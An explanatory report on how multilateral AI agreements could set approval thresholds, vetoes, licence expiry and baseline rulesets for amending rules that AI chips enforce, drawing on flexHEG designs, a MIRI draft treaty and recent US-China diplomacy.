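# Decision rules for amending hardware-enforced terms of a multilateral AI agreement

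## What it means to amend a rule that chips enforce

States would normally carry out an agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) through domestic law, inspectors and the cooperation of companies. Several research groups have proposed using the specialised chips that train and run AI models to do part of this work. A hardware-enforced term is a rule of an agreement that the chip itself applies, by refusing or limiting computations that break it. The rules on a chip at a given time make up its ruleset. To change the ruleset, the parties would issue a signed update, which is new firmware or rules that a chip accepts only if enough authorised parties have signed it cryptographically. An approver is a state or bloc whose signature counts towards the number required.

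No agreement of this kind is in force. Anyone drafting one would have to decide how many approvers must sign a change and whether any one of them can block it. That decision would affect how easily the parties can correct an outdated rule, and whether a government would risk putting such chips in its data centres.

### A compute limit, from signature to revision

Imagine an agreement with five approvers: A and B, the two largest AI powers, and three smaller parties, C, D and E. They worry that very large models will be hard to control, so they agree that nobody may use more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train a model.

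A FLOP is a floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication. Training consists mostly of these operations, so their total measures how much computation went into a model. One chip performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, about the rate of Nvidia's H100, would take more than 3,000 years to reach the limit. Ten thousand of them running at full speed would take about 116 days. The EU's AI Act already uses this measure. It classifies a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP as posing systemic risk, which gives the developer extra duties (Ansari 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*).

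Engineers now have to turn the agreed sentence into code. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a design in which a tamper-proof enclosure holds the AI chip and a second, general-purpose processor, called the guarantee processor. The guarantee processor sits between the AI chip and the rest of the world and has access to the data and instructions that pass in either direction. Guarantee processors on different chips can exchange authenticated messages, which would let them add up the operations in a training run spread over thousands of devices. Their behaviour depends on firmware, low-level software that an update can replace after the device is sold. In the invented agreement, the firmware contains the ruleset, which counts the operations in each training run and halts the run at 10²⁶. If someone breaks into the enclosure, the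 device wipes its secret keys and, in one optional configuration, permanently disables the AI chip.

The chip also needs to distinguish the parties' ruleset from anyone else's, which it can do using public-key signatures. Each approver keeps a private key, a long secret number, and publishes a matching public key. The approver uses the private key to produce a signature for a particular file, and anyone with the public key can check that signature. It can't feasibly be forged without the private key, and altering one character of the file makes it invalid. Each chip stores the five public keys and counts the valid signatures on an update. Under a k-of-n rule, any k of the n approvers can authorise a change, so a 4-of-5 chip installs the file once it carries four valid signatures. The check establishes only that someone used the keys, and it is up to each government to determine whether its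 official had the authority to do so.

Two years later, developers have learned to train equally capable models with a tenth of the computation, and C proposes lowering the limit to 10²⁵. D and E agree. A refuses because its companies have planned their next models around the current limit. B sees why a lower limit makes sense but hesitates because a future majority could use the same procedure against B.

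Existing regulation already faces pressure of this sort, in both directions. Ansari cites one group of researchers who want the EU to raise its threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP and review it periodically, and another author who calls the present figure "structurally obsolete" because capable models now need so much less compute. A lower limit is also harder to police. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that the search for hidden facilities is the first part of an enforcement regime to fail as the permitted amount of compute shrinks. Satellites reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, or some 10,000 H100-class chips, but may miss smaller ones. A four-month run takes about that many chips at the old limit, but a thousand would be enough at C's proposed limit. A hidden cluster might also consist of older chips with no ruleset on them.

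### Adoption, consent and effect

Amending an ordinary treaty takes three separate steps. Negotiators first adopt a text, which settles the wording but does not yet bind anyone. Each state then consents, often by formal ratification, which may require a vote in its legislature. The amendment takes effect later, on a fixed date or once enough states have ratified it, and governments still have to make their companies comply. The process can take years, and a state can reconsider at several points.

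A signed update can merge all of this into one event. Suppose B overcomes its doubts and adds the fourth signature to C's proposal on a 4-of-5 chip. The wording is now final, because the signed code is the text that the chip enforces. The four signatures serve as consent. The new limit applies as soon as the chips install the file, with no separate stage at which a company decides whether to obey. If B's legislature expected a vote, the lower limit would already apply in B's data centres before it could hold one. Under the usual treaty rule, A would stay under the old limit until it accepted the new one. But A's chips accept any file with four valid signatures, so the new limit would apply to A even though A had not signed.

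The cryptography does not require this. The parties could forbid their officials to sign before the legislature has voted. They could write a start date into the update, or have the new limit take effect in a state's territory only after that state has signed. Each of these restores a safeguard but slows the amendment. The treaty can also change before the chips do. All five governments might ratify a lower limit while one of them withholds its signature from the update or loses its key, and the chips would go on enforcing the old limit.

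### Who has to agree

Under unanimity, every approver must agree, so A's refusal alone blocks a change. Consensus means adoption without a formal objection, usually without a vote. A can let through a change it dislikes by staying silent. Chips count signatures, so an abstention has the same effect as a refusal unless the parties give a secretariat a key to certify that nobody objected.

A qualified majority is a required share above one half, such as four of five. Some versions add a second condition, for instance a majority within each group of states. A veto is the power of one named party to block a change that otherwise has enough support. Weighted voting gives some parties more votes than others, which can give a party a veto even if no clause grants one. Suppose A and B have three votes each, C, D and E have one each, and a change needs seven of the nine votes. Either A or B can block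 any change alone, because the other parties have only six votes between them. C, D and E can block a change only if all three withhold their votes.

For a plain k-of-n rule, the smallest group that can block a change has n − k + 1 members. Raising k by one shrinks that group by one, so making changes harder to force through always makes them easier to block, as the invented case shows.

| Rule | Who must sign | Smallest group that can block | C's proposal, with A opposed and B undecided |
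|---|---|---|---|
| 3-of-5 | Any three | Three | Passes on the signatures of C, D and E |
| 4-of-5 | Any four | Two | Passes only if B signs |
| 4-of-5 with a veto for A | Four, including A | A alone | Fails |
| Unanimity | All five | One | Fails |

These outcomes assume that the old limit continues when a proposal fails. The fallback, meaning whatever applies if the parties don't agree on a change, could instead be a restrictive baseline or a locked chip. Petrie and colleagues raise the possibility of firmware that needs regular renewal, for example every three months, without which the chip stops working. With that fallback, an approver who refuses to sign a renewal threatens to shut down everyone's data centres, including its own, rather than preserving the existing rules, which makes a veto much more powerful.

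### Revisability and credibility

Revisability is how readily the parties can change the terms when circumstances or knowledge change. Credibility is how far a party can rely on the terms staying in force and not being turned against it. The definition of credibility has two parts because B faces two risks. After B has cut back its own training, A might gather enough votes to raise the limit and race ahead. Or the others might tighten the rules in a way that hurts only B, for example by setting a lower limit for chips on B's territory or switching those chips off during a trade dispute.

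A high threshold protects B against both dangers, but it also blocks changes that B would welcome. The parties could instead require three signatures to lower the limit and five to raise it, though somebody would then have to decide whether a given update tightens or loosens the rules. An update that lowers the general limit and exempts one class of models tightens the rules for some parties and loosens them for others, and a chip that only counts signatures cannot classify it.

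Fear of abusive tightening already shapes the debate over the hardware. Ansari expects chip-importing states to resist remote disablement because it would concentrate control in a few chip-producing countries, above all the United States. The International Atomic Energy Agency, the usual model for an AI inspectorate, works with the consent of its members and cannot switch off a reactor remotely. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests that where verification mechanisms double as enforcement tools, several parties should have to approve any enforcement action. This helps only if the hardware resists tampering, since B gains little from a five-signature rule if A can secretly alter the chips in its own data centres.

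### Hardware and diplomacy at the end of 2026

Most of what the invented agreement needs does not exist yet. In April 2026, Ansari rated the readiness of 20 hardware-level mechanisms, from currently deployable to speculative. The deployable ones are largely administrative or work from outside the chip: physical inspection, export controls, cloud companies' billing records, and coarse monitoring of electricity use. Chip registries and software location checks are the next most ready and are classed as near-term engineering. Counting FLOP on the chip, which is the basis of any compute limit, still requires research and development, as do hardware off-switches and the guarantee processor.

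Multiparty cryptographic control, in which a training run starts only after several governments have signed, ranks lowest on the scale. Ansari found no prototype, and listed among the open questions how to manage the keys, how to choose the signatories and what to do when one of them fails to respond. Starting a training run differs from changing a ruleset, but a ruleset controlled by several governments would raise the same questions.

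Some of the parts are already on the market. The H100 has counters that track its operations, and at start-up it checks that its firmware carries a valid signature. But its makers designed these features for debugging and cloud security, and they do not protect the chip against someone with physical access and a laboratory. Ansari thinks a determined state could defeat such protections on individual chips but is unlikely to manage it on thousands, and worries more about a backdoor inserted during manufacture. Ansari recommends hardware on which tampering leaves evidence for inspectors.

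Estimates of the time required vary. Ansari quotes 18 months to four years for leading chip firms to develop the technology, plus four years for wide deployment, so work begun now would finish in 2032 at the earliest. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, were more optimistic about one version of the guarantee processor. They thought engineers could probably design and test it in under two years and then retrofit it to existing chips. They also stressed that physical inspection can often substitute for missing technology. Baker and colleagues likewise found whistleblower programmes and staff interviews closer to ready than devices on or beside the chip, which a state could probably circumvent until research advances. Inspections, whistleblowers and interviews can help verify that a limit is being followed, but they cannot make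 a chip apply it.

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements. One of them, published by Scher and other researchers in 2025, would locate and monitor a large fraction of the world's AI chips, according to the summary in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026). The comparison covers technical feasibility but not institutional design, so it does not address who should approve a change to an agreement.

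The US Chip Security Act would use a simpler mechanism, requiring exported AI chips to carry some means of showing whether anyone has diverted them. The text that a House committee passed in March, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), allows up to a year after enactment and a choice of methods, including periodic on-site audits and a location signal from the chip. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", but a sponsor of the bill says Nvidia's representatives privately told him they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

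In November the act was one of three chip-security bills under consideration for the annual defence bill. On 3 December the last senator whose approval was needed cleared three export-control bills to join that package (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). Even if the act passes, location checking falls well short of a hardware-enforced term. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) presents such methods as ways to detect violations rather than prevent them, and says they might later help monitor international agreements. The United States would also be setting the rule alone, and Beijing denounced the plan in July (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

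The US and Chinese governments have so far discussed other things. At their September summit in Washington, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed on a channel for AI-related incidents and a dialogue on AI in November, according to Wu's *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said beforehand that he expected the two sides to share practices for testing models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Days before the leaders met again, the two governments had still not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

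In Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump said he opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI. China's account of the meeting describes no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent did announce one point of agreement, that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI.

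None of these announced items concerns rules that chips would enforce. Chips came up as goods whose sale Washington restricts. Bessent said that Nvidia's H200 remained the most advanced chip China could buy under licence, and that Chinese orders were few because China was trying to build its own. If China succeeds, a compute limit would require chips from two rival supply chains to carry guarantee processors and the same list of approvers' keys.

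## How chips could count approvals in published designs

Three linked reports from April 2025 describe how a chip could check that enough governments have approved a change to its rules. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency commissioned the reports, which cover flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEGs). The tamper-proof enclosure and guarantee processor described above come from the overview by Petrie and colleagues. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) explains how the processor would check an update. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) discusses which governments should have to sign it.

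The idea dates from at least August 2024, when the memo *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024) proposed firmware with rules set by a multilateral process. Periodic broadcasts would renew the firmware. That same month, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) developed the proposal into a first design in *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. The approval rules have not been implemented.

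### Checking the signatures

A phone or laptop typically accepts new firmware that carries one valid signature from the manufacturer. Petrie and Aarne replace the manufacturer's single key with a list of keys and a threshold, and give a short program that applies them.

The guarantee processor starts with the new firmware file and a bundle of signatures, each labelled with a signer's name. It already stores the list of authorised signers, their public keys and k, the number of approvals required. It computes a hash of the file, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the contents, then goes through the signatures one at a time. It skips any signer who is not on the list or whom it has already counted. It checks each remaining signature against the hash and the signer's public key, and counts the signer if the signature is valid. The check succeeds once the processor has counted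 k signers, and fails if the signatures run out first.

Suppose someone sends C's proposal to a chip that requires approval from four of the five member governments. The file carries five signatures, with two from C, one each from D and E, and one from a sixth government outside the agreement. The chip counts only C, D and E as signers, so it rejects the file.

The program requires the same k signatures for every update, whether it lowers the compute limit or rewrites the list of signers. Petrie and Aarne want updates to be able to change both the list and the threshold, which would let an agreement take in new members without replacing any hardware. But on a 4-of-5 chip, B, C, D and E could also sign an update that deletes A's key, and A would then have no say over later updates. A unanimity rule would prevent this, because removing any signer would require that signer's own signature.

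That protection becomes a liability if a government loses its key. The other four can install a replacement key on a 4-of-5 chip, but a chip that requires all five signatures would never accept another update, including one to replace the lost key. In the 2024 interim report, Petrie and colleagues listed stolen or deleted keys, faulty updates and changes to who may vote among the questions that still needed research.

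Petrie and Aarne also suggest different thresholds for different kinds of update. Replacing the whole system might take a supermajority, while changing a number in a parameter file, within a range the code already permits, might take a smaller majority. In the invented agreement, the code could store the compute limit as a parameter that any three approvers may set between 10²⁵ and 10²⁷ FLOP, and require four signatures for everything else. C's proposal would then pass with the signatures of C, D and E, even without B's. A would have anticipated this and pressed for a floor of 10²⁶ when the parties negotiated the range. The arrangement makes routine revision easier by moving the hard bargaining to the initial negotiation.

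Parameters would also make it practical to require fewer approvals for tightening a rule than for loosening it, at least for terms that can be expressed as a single number. A chip could determine which kind of change was proposed by comparing the new number with the old one, even if it could not classify new code that way.

Petrie and Aarne recommend signature schemes that would withstand quantum computers. The chips may stay in service for years, and anyone who could forge signatures could produce every required signature alone, however many the parties had agreed to require.

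### Getting operators to install an update

A valid update has no effect until somebody installs it. Voluntary installation would be enough if the chips only produced evidence of how their owners had used them, because the evidence would show which ruleset was loaded. It would fail for a hardware-enforced term, because A's data centres could keep the old file. Sending the chips an order to stop would not work either because, as Petrie and colleagues point out, the owner controls what information reaches a device and could block the message.

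The designs therefore make continued operation depend on a message that the owner wants to receive. In Petrie and Aarne's scheme, a chip periodically needs a new licence, and each licence specifies the oldest firmware version it covers. The guarantee processor stops the AI chip if too much time has passed since the last licence, or if the firmware is older than the licence allows. The licence can arrive by any channel, so the scheme also works in a data centre with no internet connection.

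The length of each licence determines how long an operator can ignore a new rule. With three-month licences, a company that had just renewed could train under the old limit for about 90 days. That is more than three-quarters of the time that the 10,000 chips in the earlier example need to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. Shorter licences reduce the delay but give operators more work, especially at isolated sites. A secure site could receive frequent licences without risking leaks by using a data diode, a device that lets data flow in but not out.

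David "Davidad" Dalrymple, who developed the original flexHEG concept, wants much faster updates. In *flexHEG*, a talk setting out the specification, he calls for rulesets that can change about every ten minutes, so that the system could also respond to an AI emergency. A chip could check five signatures in far less time than that, but five governments could hardly negotiate a rule so quickly. They would presumably have to authorise officials in advance to sign certain kinds of emergency change. A parameter with a narrow permitted range and a low approval threshold would suit that purpose better than a new ruleset needing everyone's approval.

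### Unanimity for changes, a majority to carry on

In the configuration that Aarne and Petrie consider simple and probably workable, every approver must sign a new ruleset. Each ruleset specifies how long it lasts, for example three months, after which the chip locks unless its owner has installed a successor. If the approvers cannot agree on a successor in time, a majority of them can extend the current ruleset.

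Aarne and Petrie expect the approvers to be a few major states, or blocs of states, whose public keys the factory loads into the guarantee processor. Unanimity is meant to ensure that a rule reflects real agreement about a risk and doesn't just serve one group's political aims. But it also lets the most risk-tolerant approver decide how much risk the whole system accepts, because nothing stricter can pass without that approver's signature. Adding approvers tends to raise the level of risk accepted and slows every negotiation. They would therefore keep the number small and give lesser powers a stake by letting a bloc of them act as one approver.

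The expiry date keeps chips' firmware current even when policy has not changed. Engineers will find bugs, and new training methods will create gaps between a rule's wording and its drafters' intent. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the earliest firmware might last only a month, and that lifetimes could lengthen as it matures and shorten again if AI starts to change faster.

They also consider not forcing updates. Chips would report which firmware version they were running, and governments would retaliate against anyone running an old one. If the chips allowed a return to older firmware, an operator could report the new version and then go back to the old one. If the chips prevented this, a state could still delay installing the update until its rivals had installed it, and would then be the only one able to do what the new rule forbids.

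The majority extension prevents any single approver from using the expiry date to threaten a general shutdown.

In the invented agreement, this configuration lets A veto any new rule, including C's proposal. The 10²⁶ limit then continues as long as three of the five approvers keep extending it. A and B have only two signatures between them, so if C, D and E all refuse to extend, the ruleset lapses and the chips lock everywhere. Those three smaller parties presumably have fewer data centres to lose, so they could threaten to let the ruleset expire unless A accepted a lower limit. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that some people might welcome such leverage as a way to make leading states share the benefits of AI or accept stricter safety rules.

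The main alternative is a k-of-n vote, perhaps with more votes for some states than others and even a few for large companies. Aarne and Petrie doubt that major powers would accept it, because a coalition could outvote any state without enough votes to block a change alone. The coalition might slow down a type of chip or model that only that state uses much, out of political hostility or to force it to share its technology. They see no clear way to guarantee that rules will be neutral. Major states would therefore insist on a blocking share of the votes, which would in effect make them approvers. Aarne and Petrie put that share at n − k votes, but blocking takes n − k + 1, because a state with n − k votes leaves the others exactly the k they need.

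This prediction is more about what powerful states would demand in bargaining than about which rule would work best. Aarne and Petrie also give an argument for a supermajority rule. It could restrain a state that was gaining too much power, and governments might agree to it if none of them knew which state would eventually need restraining.

### Three approvers and the hostage problem

Extensions create an opportunity to cheat. Suppose A, B and C are the only approvers, and new evidence persuades all three to sign a stricter ruleset. If one signature is enough for an extension, A can secretly extend the old ruleset and keep using it in some of its data centres. The chips there cannot detect that a newer ruleset exists.

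Requiring more signatures makes this harder, but it also makes it easier to bring the whole system to a halt.

| Signatures needed to extend | Who can lock every chip by refusing | Who can secretly keep the old rules alive |
|---|---|---|
| One | All three together | Any one |
| Two | Any two | Any two |
| Three | Any one | All three together |

With a two-signature rule, A and B can coerce C by refusing to extend the ruleset. C's signature alone is not enough, so C must meet their demands or its chips will lock when the ruleset expires. A and B's own chips would lock too, so carrying out the threat would also hurt them. It would hurt a party much less if that party had found a way around the restrictions on its own hardware, because a lockdown would then disable only its rivals' chips. Aarne and Petrie single this out as an especially dangerous case.

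A and B could also sign an extension and give the file only to their own operators. C's chips would accept the same file, so one leaked copy would end the blockade, but C might have to find one quickly. A requirement to publish every signed file would prevent this. Davidad asks for something similar, that policies be publicly disclosed, at least in large part, and that no government have a secret way to shut down a computation.

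The trade-off in the table applies to any number of approvers. If m of n must sign an extension, m of them can collude to keep the old rules in force, and n − m + 1 can force a lockdown by refusing to sign. The two numbers always add up to n + 1. Under a simple majority, either abuse takes two of three approvers, or five of nine. More approvers therefore make both abuses harder to organise, but they also slow agreement on every new ruleset.

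Aarne and Petrie describe two technical remedies for secret extensions, which the parties could combine with a higher threshold. The first is for chips to report their firmware version to the other parties and refuse ever to reinstall an older one. But a dishonest government might move some of its chips to a hidden data centre and claim that they had gone missing in transit. The second is to lock each approver's private key inside its own guarantee processor, which would number its signatures in sequence and refuse to produce two that conflicted. Aarne and Petrie leave the details to future research. Petrie and Aarne note that this kind of assurance is difficult in general, because anyone can prove that a government signed a file by producing the signature, but proving that it did not sign one would probably require evidence from every device that holds its key.

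### Vetoes over all operation, and a guaranteed minimum

The parties could also accept a lockdown as legitimate instead of guarding against it. Aarne and Petrie consider a system in which AI development may continue only while every major stakeholder consents, on the grounds that its consequences would be global and possibly existential. They think this would be more practical if the hardware can separate research from deployment. A dispute would then stop the training of new models, while chips running existing models in critical systems would keep working under a basic set of rules. Such a system would put pressure on everyone to agree, but unevenly, because a state far behind in AI might welcome a pause and have little reason to sign.

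The flexHEG reports call the basic set of rules a baseline ruleset. A chip would revert to it, instead of locking, when its current ruleset expired. The reports compare it to a bill of rights because it would guarantee users certain kinds of computation that no later update could take away.

The simplest baseline limits the size of a cluster, meaning a group of chips working together. In the interim report's version, chips can exchange data only slowly unless they first form a cluster. To form one, they verify with one another which chips belong to it and that their combined speed is below a cap. Chips in the cluster can then communicate quickly and run anything. Their traffic with outside chips stays slow, so an operator can't join many small clusters into a large one. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a baseline could also allow particular jobs that the authorities have permanently approved,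 such as running a model known to be safe. Permanent approval is risky because a model's potential for misuse may become clear only after its release. And if a single state could approve its own jobs, it could undermine the international rules.

The 2024 interim report paired k-of-n approval of updates with a permanent right to return to the baseline. An outvoted party could refuse the new rules and still run small workloads. By 2025 Aarne and Petrie were less confident that this would satisfy a major power. They thought a generous baseline might make the majority extension unnecessary and would make k-of-n approval easier to accept. But they thought major states would probably still refuse to risk being shut out of frontier research indefinitely.

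Choosing the level is also difficult. Petrie and Aarne explain that a generous baseline leaves little for the agreement to govern, while a very strict one offers little more protection than having none. The parties also cannot correct a mistake later without the users' cooperation, because the baseline is meant to be impossible to revoke. In the invented agreement, developers needed only a tenth of the computation after two years, so a cluster cap that looked safe at signature could be ten times too high by then. The interim report therefore recommends setting the cap conservatively.

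### Limits on future rules

Davidad wants updates to be able to restrict later updates irreversibly, so that governments can credibly promise never to use the system for certain purposes. The specification also calls for a quorum to be able to change the rules for approving updates. One government or a small group could then start the system and bring in others later, using the same chips.

The first of these requirements is supposed to prevent the approvers from changing some things, but the second lets them change almost anything, including who the approvers are. To meet both, a chip would need a bottom layer of firmware that no update could alter, however many governments signed it. That layer would check each proposed ruleset and reject any that broke a permanent restriction.

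Petrie and colleagues, including Dalrymple, concluded that this was most likely infeasible, at least in early versions. Engineers would need a formal language for writing rules that is broad enough for future needs and simple enough to reason about. They would have to define terms such as "backdoor" and "kill switch" precisely in that language and get the permanent layer almost perfect at the first attempt. Even then, governments with the power to make rules might decline to limit themselves. Aarne and Petrie add that states would most want a ban on rulesets that disadvantage a particular country, which is especially hard to express in code.

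A narrower promise looks more achievable. A chip could enforce a permanent rule that the compute limit may not fall below 10²⁴ FLOP, because it would only have to compare two numbers. This would not protect B against other forms of discrimination, such as a rule aimed at the type of chip it uses.

Aarne and Petrie regard one general restriction as relatively feasible, a ratchet that lets updates loosen the rules but never tighten them. The parties can get much the same effect by leaving updates voluntary, because operators will install only those that give them more freedom. Each operator then judges an update's overall effect, so the chip doesn't have to classify the update.

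Under such a ratchet, C could never get its lower limit, however strong the evidence for it. The parties also couldn't add a new kind of enforcement or make operators fix a flaw that let them do more than the parties intended. A ratchet therefore makes sense only if the rules start strict. Aarne and Petrie imagine one following a major AI incident, when governments agree that the danger is real but disagree about its extent. The governments would ban all workloads above a moderate size on the new chips and add exceptions as they learned what was safe. Data centres running approved models would get the new chips first, and research would move onto them gradually after a general pause. The scheme would still weaken over time, since better algorithms could make even workloads below the threshold dangerous.

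The interim report also uses the word "ratchet", but for the opposite fear that compulsory updates could make the rules ever more intrusive. Its permanent baseline was meant to prevent that.

Petrie and colleagues also describe binding commitments, under which no party can outvote another. An owner places its own chips under a rule that it cannot lift for a fixed period. Other parties can verify this and make matching commitments in return. If everyone is expected to renew well before the deadline, a failure to renew serves as a warning. The parties can also take turns, each committing a portion of its chips at a time. This arrangement would protect B from a hostile majority, but B could rely on A's restraint only until A's current commitment expired. For the first generation of devices, Petrie and colleagues thought that verification without forced updates, perhaps combined with binding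 commitments, came closest to what Dalrymple had originally wanted.

### When breaking the agreement would pay

All these arrangements assume that states stay in the agreement. Aarne and Petrie test this assumption with a simple game between two rival powers, each of which can comply or secretly break the rules. Once one side detects the other cheating, it abandons the agreement too, and an unrestricted race begins.

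Compliance by both sides is worth 1 to each of them. Winning the race is worth W, while losing it is worth nothing, the same as a catastrophe that harms both. Let d be the probability that the race ends in catastrophe. Let p be the probability that the side that cheated first wins if there is no catastrophe. The cheater can then expect W × (1 − d) × p. Compliance is stable as long as this is less than 1, which means

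p < 1 / (W × (1 − d)).

In the main example, winning is worth 1.5 and catastrophe has a probability of 0.1. The threshold is 1 / (1.5 × 0.9), or 0.74, so a state would need odds of about three to one in its favour before cheating made sense. Other values change the result considerably.

| Value of winning, W | Probability of catastrophe, d | Cheating pays if p is above |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.10 | 0.74 |
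| 1.5 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.75 |

The 0.1 probability of catastrophe rests partly on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers, whose median answer gave at least a 5 per cent chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction. Aarne and Petrie doubled the 5 per cent because the survey question allowed for possible international coordination and probably left out lesser disasters, such as a war between great powers over AI.

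The estimate of W, the value of winning, has less support. A state that cared little about gains beyond its present position would put W near 1, while one that valued extra territory and resources in proportion to their size would put it between 2 and 10. The figure of 1.5 is a compromise. If W were 5 and the risk of catastrophe stayed the same, the threshold would fall to 0.22, and even a state that would probably lose a race would do better to start one.

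The inequality also implies that a state never gains by cheating if the risk of catastrophe is high enough. Aarne and Petrie give the cut-off as 1/W, where W is the value of winning, but their formula gives 1 − 1/W, which is one-third when W is 1.5. They concede that the result is unrealistic anyway, because a state sure of victory could use some of its lead to proceed more carefully.

They also acknowledge that a government would probably prefer defeat by a rival to destruction by AI. That makes racing more attractive than it is in the model. If defeat is worth 0.3 instead of zero, for instance, the threshold in the main example drops from 0.74 to about 0.68.

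The same formula applies to the decision to join. A state with an 80 per cent chance of winning would stay out under the main example's values, because it could expect 1.08 from racing. It would join if it estimated the risk of catastrophe at more than one in six, or if the weaker side offered concessions that made the agreement worth more to it.

Aarne and Petrie then compare enforced rulesets with agreements that rely on verification alone. They conclude that, in most cases, chips that only report forbidden work would hold an agreement together better than chips that refuse to do it. Under verification alone, a state that catches its rival cheating can respond in kind at once, because nothing in its own hardware prevents it. The cheater gains little from moving first, and p stays near 0.5. In the main example, cheating is then worth about 0.68, well below the value of complying.

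Under an enforced ruleset, a state that has secretly learned to escape the rules may gain a much longer lead, because its rivals' chips stay bound by them until the rivals also find a way out. If that raises p to 0.8, cheating is worth 1.08 and the agreement is no longer stable. A flaw that affected many chips at once would be worse than one that required physical work on each chip, and Aarne and Petrie think even the possibility might deter some states from joining.

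Verification leaves every party with a large stock of unrestricted chips, so if the agreement collapses, the race that follows could be very fast. Enforced rules slow an open withdrawal because the departing state has to manufacture new chips without the restrictions. They would also be safer if a few hours of cheating could produce a decisive advantage, although in 2025 Aarne and Petrie did not find that particularly plausible.

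The model has two players and no voting rule, so it cannot be used to rank approval thresholds. But the danger it shows in enforced rulesets depends partly on who must sign. Suppose A has escaped the rules on its own chips and the other four states discover it. Under unanimity, A could use the veto that protects a major power from a hostile coalition to block any update that would release the others. They would have to either extend the old ruleset, which now binds only them, or let it expire, which would lock their chips. If the chips required only four of the five signatures, B, C, D and E could free themselves without A's signature.

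## Who could change the terms under draft AI agreements

The flexHEG reports describe how chips could count approvals, but several draft agreements specify which governments would give them or what voting formula would apply. The most detailed is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that expects superintelligence built with present methods to kill everyone. The agreement would prevent anyone from building superintelligence, defined as AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks, until they could do so safely, possibly for decades.

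The draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a hundredth of the limit in the invented agreement. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips would have to be housed in a declared and monitored facility. Human inspectors would do most of the checking at first, but Article VII also allows controls on the chips themselves, including remote deactivation and limits on their speed and the bandwidth between them. Once chips with these controls existed, whoever could change the agreement's rules could change what the chips would do.

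### Two governments with a veto each

Article III gives the main powers to an Executive Council, whose first members are the United States and China. The Council acts by consensus, so nothing changes if its members disagree. A Coalition Technical Body does the daily work under the Council, led by a Director-General whom the Council appoints for four years. Either Council member can veto the technical body's decisions. Other states may join the agreement, and the Council could expand, but MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes the Council's membership as "initially and perhaps ultimately" the two founders.

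Scher and colleagues kept the Council small on purpose. They argue that an agreement wouldn't work without the two leading AI powers, and that it can respond fastest if few governments have to approve a change. The draft doesn't discuss signatures on updates, but the natural equivalent on a chip is a 2-of-2 rule, which would require both powers to sign each update.

The Council also needs consensus to use remote deactivation, which Article VII reserves for it when nobody can verify a facility's compliance. The United States and China could each block the shutdown of their own chips, and together they could shut down any other party's. Short-notice inspections also need consensus, so either Council member could refuse one on its own territory.

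Article IV also lets American and Chinese inspectors each veto any training run above 10²² FLOP, whichever country it takes place in. Both must approve the run in writing and on site, and either can demand modifications. The draft does not limit their grounds for refusing.

### Which procedure applies to which rule

Like the Chemical Weapons Convention, the draft separates technical changes from amendments. Amendments under Article XIV change the main text, including the purposes of its articles and the governance structure. They take effect when the Council reaches consensus. The technical body can change specific definitions and methods, including the compute thresholds, but either member can veto these changes.

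If waiting would pose a security risk, the Director-General can act alone and immediately change the compute thresholds, the size of cluster that needs monitoring, or the boundaries of restricted research. The change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it.

These articles are not fully consistent. Under Article III, the technical body proposes changes, which suggests that a change does not take effect until both Council members agree. Under Articles IV and XIV, it makes changes subject to a veto, which suggests that a change stands unless somebody objects. The two readings give different results if one government stays silent, perhaps because its officials disagree among themselves.

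Anyone who put the rule on chips would have to decide whether silence counts as consent, because a chip that counts signatures treats silence as refusal. Giving the technical body a key could avoid this, but the draft sets no period after which silence would count as consent.

The rules on research have a different gap. Article VIII lets the technical body redefine restricted research through the process in Article III. But Article III's list of articles open to routine technical changes omits Article VIII, as does the similar list in Article XIV. Only the emergency clause mentions research. On a strict reading, the Director-General could quickly widen the research ban under that clause, but the technical body could not make the same change through the ordinary process. The commentary is written as if it could, and an earlier version of the draft included Article VIII in both lists, so the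 omission may be a drafting error.

It is also unclear whether a Council member can veto an emergency change before the thirty days are up. The general veto covers all the technical body's decisions, but using it on the first day would defeat the purpose of the emergency clause. The text also does not prevent the Director-General from issuing the same order again on day 31. A single government could not remove a Director-General who did this, because a recall requires consensus, but it could block a second term.

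### A party without a seat

Suppose A and B form the Council in the invented agreement, and C, D and E are ordinary parties. C can recommend its lower limit, which the Council must consider but need not adopt, even if D and E support it. If A and B instead raise the limit tenfold, the new limit applies to all five.

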